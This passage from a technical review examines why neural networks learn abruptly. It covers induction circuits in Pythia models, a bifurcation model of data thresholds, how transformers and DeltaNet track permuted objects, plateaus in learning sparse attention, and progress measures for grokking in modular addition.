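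An induction circuit fits this design less well because its parts can have other uses and receive small gradients of their own. Dong reports that removing one part from trained Pythia models typically left only 17 per cent of a skill. But Barez and colleagues, discussing induction heads, point out that removing a component from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. It does not show that the component was useless while the circuit was forming.

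Dong's forecasts for language models are more impressive than the theory behind them. In five Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about 1.24 times the training step at which a previous-token head appeared. With this ratio fixed in advance, forecasts for six other Pythia models had a median error of 5 per cent, though five of the six were versions trained on deduplicated data. OLMo 1B had almost the same ratio. The step at which a previous-token head appears can therefore be used to predict, at least partly, when induction heads will appear.

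The ratio provides little support for a rare event, however. In Dong's formula it corresponds to $p\approx0.8$, which is not rare, and Dong accepts that real circuits do not form by blind search. Two parts that grow steadily at related speeds would also produce a fixed ratio. The spread of waiting times would be a better test, because waiting times for rare random events have a standard deviation about as large as their mean. Dong observed nearly this much spread in the hardest cells of a toy task, but almost none in the easy ones. In language models, Aoyama and colleagues found similar formation times across three seeds for each of six settings. This suggests steady growth, but the sample is small.

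### A threshold in the training data

Dong also derives a bifurcation whose control parameter is the share $c$ of relevant data. If $\phi$ measures how complete the circuit is, then

$$\dot\phi=c\,G(\phi)-r\phi ,$$

where $G$ is the growth from relevant data and $r$ is the rate at which training on other data undoes it. If an incomplete circuit earns almost nothing, $G$ is much smaller than $\phi$ near zero. As an illustration, take $G=\phi^{3/2}(1-\phi)$ and $r=0.05$. A partly or fully formed circuit can then be a fixed point only if $c\sqrt\phi\,(1-\phi)=0.05$. Since $\sqrt\phi\,(1-\phi)$ never exceeds 0.385, there is no solution when $c$ is below 0.13. At that value, a stable and an unstable fixed point appear in a saddle-node bifurcation. The zero state stays stable above it, so the circuit still needs noise or a head start to form.

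To look for such a threshold, Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on text mixed with repeated passages. No induction circuit formed in 12 runs with up to 26 per cent repeated passages, but one formed in four of five runs with 28 per cent. In a separate toy task, circuits that had already formed survived in all eight runs when the share of relevant data fell to 2 per cent, in two of eight at 0.1 per cent, and in none at zero.

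These results are good evidence that the data mix can determine whether a circuit forms and survives, but they do not establish a general threshold for pretraining. We cannot tell from a run of limited length whether a transition is impossible or just very slow, and the public Pythia models formed induction heads on ordinary text with much larger batches. The derivation also relies on a simplified model of attention.

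Whether and when the circuit forms also depends on the state of the other heads. When Dong trained on plain text for 600 steps before adding the repeated passages, the delay roughly doubled, from 506 to 1,108 steps. After 3,600 steps of plain text, no circuit formed in the next 4,400 steps. Resetting only the query and key weights restored learning in all six runs, while resetting the value and output weights did so in none. Heads whose attention patterns have become fixed on other tasks are apparently hard to incorporate into the circuit.

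### Assembly and the other two readings

Circuit assembly complements the dynamical reading by identifying the quantities that the dynamical equations describe. These are the strengths of attention, matching and copying, which change slowly along the plateau and then rise together. Assembly adds the claim that particular parts delay one another, which researchers can test by clamping. Predicting how long the delay lasts also requires an equation for how the parts grow.

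Another experiment by Singh and colleagues bears on whether this growth involves a bifurcation. They fixed the attention pattern of one induction head at different strengths, from perfect matching down to none, and let the rest of the network learn. As the strength fell, the smooth exponential curve became slower and gradually turned into the usual plateau and drop. They report no sudden threshold, as expected for a saddle passage without weight decay. The evidence is incomplete because the other heads remained active and could take over when the fixed head was weak.

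The relation to singular learning theory is looser. A circuit strength can serve as the order parameter of a Bayesian transition, as in the calculation by Lavie's group for a single copying head, but the reduced models of the whole circuit contain no posterior and do not test the free energy formula. When Gibson's group weakened one gradient, the loss surface stayed the same, and so did the posterior and the free energy of every solution. Yet the change affected whether some training sets led first to an induction head or to memorisation. The formula therefore does not account for which circuit forms first, because that depends on how fast each one grows. Free energy might still help to explain why a model later abandons its induction head.

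## Sudden learning of algorithms and state tracking

An induction circuit copies a token already in the text, whereas state tracking requires a result that the text does not contain, such as the current order of several objects after a series of swaps. State tracking is a useful test of the bifurcation interpretation because recurrent networks and transformers have to solve the task in different ways.

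### Two ways to follow shuffled objects

Suppose four objects start in the order A B C D and a model reads four instructions.

| Step | Instruction | Recurrent network: stored order | Transformer: after layer 1 | Transformer: after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | swap places 1 and 2 | B A C D | | |
| 2 | swap places 3 and 4 | B A D C | steps 1–2: swap within each half | |
| 3 | swap places 2 and 3 | B D A C | | |
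| 4 | swap places 1 and 4 | C D A B | steps 3–4: reverse the row | steps 1–4: A B C D becomes C D A B |

The recurrent network applies each instruction to the order it has stored. The transformer combines the instructions before applying them to any objects. In the first layer, the position of step 2 retrieves the instruction from step 1 and combines the two swaps into an instruction to swap the objects within each half of the row. The position of step 4 combines steps 3 and 4 in the same way into an instruction to reverse the row. In the second layer, the position of step 4 retrieves the combined instruction from step 2 and combines it with its own. Swapping within each half turns A B C D into B A D C, and reversing that gives C D A B.

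This works because composing permutations is associative, so the model can group the steps in any way that keeps their order. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is the combined instruction at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{t,\ell}=h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\;h_{t,\,\ell-1},$$

with the earlier steps on the left. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so 100 steps need seven layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can simulate any system with finitely many states in this way, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

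Some tasks need even fewer layers. The parity of a permutation is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. One layer is enough to find the parity of a whole sequence. Uniform attention measures the share of instructions that are odd permutations, and the MLP computes from this whether their number is odd. A fixed number of layers can also track the full order of three objects, however long the sequence is. Liu and colleagues prove that no fixed number is enough for five objects at a reasonable width, unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same.

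A recurrent network that has to remember the order of five objects through a pause needs 120 activity states, one for each possible order, that are stable or change very slowly. If training starts with one attractor and ends with 120, bifurcations must occur, although slow regions such as ghosts can form without a bifurcation. A transformer has to learn which earlier position each layer should read and how to combine two permutations, but it does not have to hold a state steady while the same rule acts on it repeatedly. If a transformer suddenly learns to track state, the cause is therefore more likely to be the assembly of a circuit than a bifurcation of this kind.

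### What trained transformers learn

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects to find out which method transformers use. The models had to give the order of the objects after each permutation. Most experiments used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model already trained on text.

Some of the trained models appeared to use the pairwise method. The others appeared to work out the parity first, which halves the number of possible orders, and then determine the rest by a similar pairwise process. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model simulated the steps one by one.

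| Test | Pairwise models | Parity-first models |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the first permutation, then restore the original vectors at the early positions in one layer | the stretch of early positions that no longer matters grows roughly exponentially with depth | similar, but restoring middle layers recovers part of the answer without its parity |
| Read the parity from the hidden vectors with a linear classifier | impossible, or possible only in the last layer | possible from early layers on |
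| Inspect the attention patterns | a rough tree that reaches further back in later layers | some early heads attend mainly to odd permutations |
| Lengthen the sequence | parity and order become unreliable at the same length | parity remains accurate for longer than the order |

The tests agreed, which makes the division into two groups convincing. They provide less evidence about the exact computation, because other methods could produce the same results. The parity-first models also varied between runs in how they determine the rest of the answer.

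Li and colleagues examined the training of two models on five objects in more detail. Both became accurate on short sequences first, then gradually on longer ones, instead of improving at all lengths at once. The pairwise model learned parity and order together, while the parity-first model learned parity for all 100 steps before it learned the order. Guessing among the 120 possible orders gives a loss of 4.79 nats per prediction, and knowing the parity reduces this to 4.09, so the loss can fall well before the model gives correct answers. The training curves are evidence of stages, not of a sudden jump. The paper's introduction mentions phase transitions in the training loss, but the analysis does not measure how abrupt any change was.

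Reordering the training data was enough to change which method a model learned. A Bayesian posterior does not depend on the order of the samples, so differences in free energy cannot explain why one run learned the pairwise method and another did not. The method also depended on earlier training. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the pairwise method, but training them on parity alone before the main task consistently switched them to the parity-first method. As with induction circuits, the components a model already has influence which circuit forms next.

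A related task does produce a sudden drop in the loss. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers to write out the running sums of a list of numbers, modulo a fixed number. The earlier sums are part of the text, so the model can add the next number to the last sum. The model can therefore learn this task abruptly without tracking a hidden state.

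### Linear recurrent networks on code

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the shuffling task into text that resembles a Python session. Commands rearrange five variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the current order. A model trained to predict the next token gets direct feedback about the order only at the print statements.

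The group trained three kinds of model with 280 million parameters on 15,000 such sessions. One was a transformer. The others were versions of DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network that updates its state $H$ by

$$H_i=(I-\beta_i k_ik_i^{\mathsf T})H_{i-1}+\beta_i k_iv_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

The network computes the unit vector $k_i$, the vector $v_i$ and the number $\beta_i$ from the current input. If $v_i$ is zero, the update multiplies the part of the state along $k_i$ by $1-\beta_i$ and leaves the rest unchanged. One version limits $\beta_i$ to between 0 and 1, and the other allows values up to 2.

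Swapping two numbers shows why the range of $\beta$ matters. Let the state contain the numbers 1 and 0, and let $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. With $\beta=2$, the update exchanges the numbers. With $\beta=1$, it replaces both with 0.5, so their original order is lost. Smaller shortfalls accumulate. At $\beta=1.9$, each swap shrinks the difference between the numbers by 10 per cent, leaving about 0.1 per cent of the original difference after 64 swaps.

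Only the DeltaNet with the wider range learned to track the variables reliably. It succeeded with all five seeds and on sessions longer than those in training. One head in layer 12 consistently had values of $\beta$ near 2. When Siems and colleagues reduced the range of $\beta$ in that head, the model could no longer track the variables. The same change in any other head had no effect.

The pairwise construction proves that transformers can still represent the state-tracking computation, and Li's models learned to follow 100 steps. But those models trained on about 900,000 sequences and received the correct order after every step. Sparse feedback is a likely reason for the failure, since a pretrained transformer in another experiment by Siems and colleagues lost accuracy as print statements became rarer.

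Linear recurrent networks have trouble when a command has a random outcome that the text does not show. The model has to store a probability for each possible order and rescale the probabilities whenever a print statement rules some orders out. A linear update cannot rescale them, so the stored values can shrink. In one worked example, they halve each round and are below a millionth of their original size after 20 rounds.

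DeltaNet's state passes from token to token under fixed weights, so researchers could take the weights from successive checkpoints and look for bifurcations, as they do with other recurrent networks. The update rule suggests they might find the network approaching period doubling. When the same swap repeats, each update multiplies the part of the state along $k$ by $1-\beta$, which reaches the period-doubling threshold of −1 at $\beta=2$. Because $\beta$ cannot exceed 2, training can bring the network to this threshold but not past it. When $\beta=0$, every state is a fixed point, so the network can also store an order without a separate attractor for each one.

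The experiments show that the range of dynamics an architecture permits can determine whether it learns to track state. Because they compare finished models, they do not establish whether $\beta$ approached 2 gradually or suddenly, or whether a bifurcation accompanied the new skill.

### Learning where to attend

Like an induction circuit, the pairwise method requires heads that attend to one particular earlier position. Researchers call such attention patterns sparse, and several studies attribute plateaus to the difficulty of learning them.

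Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a task in which a model receives $T$ random vectors with $d$ components each and must apply a fixed matrix to the last one. The model has to learn both the matrix and the fact that only the last vector matters. Under the simplifying assumptions of the analysis, two numbers describe the training: $w$ measures how far the model's matrix has aligned with the correct one, and $a$ is the extra attention score of the last vector. Both start at zero, and early in training

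$$\dot w\approx\frac{1+a}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \dot a\approx\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}.$$

The solution is $w=\sinh(t/T\sqrt d)$ and $a=\cosh(t/T\sqrt d)-1$. At first $w$ grows in proportion to time, while $a$ grows with the square of time because attention gets no useful gradient until the matrix has begun to align. Then $w$ and $a$ speed up each other's growth, and the loss drops. As in the Markov-chain model by Gibson's group, the loss has a slight slope at the starting point, so that point is almost a saddle.

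As in Muşat's item-label task, a longer sequence dilutes the signal. In simulations, the plateau length grew as $T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$. Repeating the relevant vector $B$ times within each sequence shortened the plateau by almost exactly a factor of $B$.

Repetition across sequences also helped. If the same relevant vector appears in a share $p$ of the training sequences, theory predicts a plateau shorter by a factor of

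$$\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}.$$

For $d=64$ and $p=0.25$, this factor is 2.1. The model quickly learns what to do with the repeated vector. This draws attention to the correct position, and the sharper attention then helps the model learn from all the other vectors.

Two-layer transformers trained with Adam had similar plateaus, but with different exponents. When Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers on item-label pairs, the time before the skill emerged grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, close to the exponent of 2 that Muşat and colleagues derived. They suspect the exponent is high because two sparse patterns have to form together. Repetition within a sequence made the skill emerge up to about four times as fast, and repetition across sequences about twice as fast. But with too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent label, that failed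 on sequences without repetition.

Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models acquire the same skill at different times depending on the seed. In one of their other tasks, a one-layer transformer read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits. It learned the output bits abruptly and at different times, in an order that varied between seeds. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct input bits from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the task almost immediately.

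In their other task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the three correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length. The models still had to learn the rules for computing each cell, so this is strong causal evidence that attention was the bottleneck.

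With 32 input bits, the parity task was almost unlearnable unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 of 32 bits, but only 32 ways to choose one and one way to choose all, so a search among patterns would explain the result. But as in Dong's parity task, partial progress barely reduces the loss, so sparse attention may be easier to learn in ordinary text than this experiment suggests.

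It is also uncertain whether "search" accurately describes this process. Models with more heads learned faster, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest this is because each head searches independently. In the model by Zucchet and colleagues, however, attention follows a weak gradient from the beginning and doesn't have to find the solution by chance. The variation between Pythia seeds fits both accounts, since the timing of gradual growth also depends on the starting weights.

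Gopalani and Hu observed gradual growth directly in a one-head transformer trained to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. The share of attention on the correct positions increased noticeably while the loss was still nearly flat, and eventually reached about 0.8. Weakening attention to these positions during training prolonged the plateau. Giving a new model the trained attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but giving it the trained MLP, or the trained embeddings and output layer, did not.

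In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a four-layer model to fill in missing entries in 7 × 7 matrices. The matrices had rank two, which makes it possible to infer missing entries from visible ones. For about 15,000 steps, the model copied the visible entries and predicted values close to zero for the missing ones. Then its error dropped sharply. After training, the group reset one type of component to random weights and retrained only those components.

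| Component retrained | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| token embeddings | no plateau |
| MLPs | no plateau |
| attention layers | plateau and sudden drop, earlier than in ordinary training |
| positional embeddings, which encode where a token is | longest plateau, with a drop just before step 40,000 |

Trained alone with the finished parts frozen, the positional embeddings took more than twice as long as the whole model had taken in ordinary training. Freezing those parts must have made learning harder, probably because the trained heads could read positions only from particular directions. Singh's group had a similar problem when they gave a new network the first layer from another run. A long plateau for a component trained alone is therefore weak evidence that it causes the plateau in ordinary training.

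Correct attention was not enough either. When Gopalani and colleagues put the final attention weights into the model from step 4,000, it did no better on the missing entries. In Pythia, attention patterns from a later checkpoint did help an earlier one, but the two checkpoints were consecutive, so the rest of the earlier network was probably almost able to use them.

### Progress before the jump in modular addition

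Researchers can measure hidden progress more precisely when they know the complete algorithm that a network learns. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. The model trained on 30 per cent of all pairs and soon memorised them, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

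The network places the numbers on a circle and adds them as angles. For several frequencies $k$, it represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of $2\pi ka/113$. It then combines these values using trigonometric identities and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

If the weights $\alpha_k$ are positive, every term is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer, whose cosine is 1, from its closest competitors, whose cosine is 0.998. The network used five frequencies with different closest competitors, so their sum separates the correct answer more clearly. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. Removing any of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing other frequencies did not.

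Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two measures of progress. The restricted loss is computed from only the parts of the output that belong to the circuit, so it falls as the circuit improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead of memorised answers.

| Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
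|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | remains low | drops suddenly | continues to fall | levels off |

The circuit thus developed over thousands of epochs while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. As in Yang's runs, the networks did not generalise without regularisation.

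This plateau also differs from those in the attention tasks because it is in the loss on unseen pairs, which training does not minimise. That loss can remain flat while the quantity being minimised still falls. Weight decay steadily shrank the weights between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. This steady change does not rule out Yang's interpretation of grokking as a delayed escape from a saddle, since the weights can also change gradually as they leave one.

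Both measures require the frequencies of the finished circuit, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will occur. The measures may also miss other solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same task.

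### Which readings the experiments support

Most of these results support the circuit interpretation, a dynamical interpretation based on slow growth near a saddle, or both. None of them locates a bifurcation or compares the free energies of two solutions.

| Experiment | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Tracking permutations (Li and colleagues) | Circuits, because several tests identify two internal methods. The effect of data order also points to the dynamics of training. The curves do not establish an abrupt transition. |
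| Tracking variables in code (Siems and colleagues) | None directly. The results make recurrent dynamics relevant to state tracking, but not to abrupt learning in transformers. |
| Attending to one relevant vector (Zucchet and colleagues) | Dynamics, because the equations produce a plateau through slow mutual growth, without a threshold. |
| Supplying attention patterns (Baherwani and colleagues; Gopalani and Hu) | Circuits, with attention as the part that delays the rest. The gradual growth of attention also fits the dynamical reading. |
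| Matrix completion (Gopalani and colleagues) | Circuits, because finished attention weights help only when other components can use them. |
| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Circuits, because the algorithm forms before accuracy jumps. The switch to a solution with smaller weights is compatible with singular learning theory, but weight size is not the local learning coefficient. |
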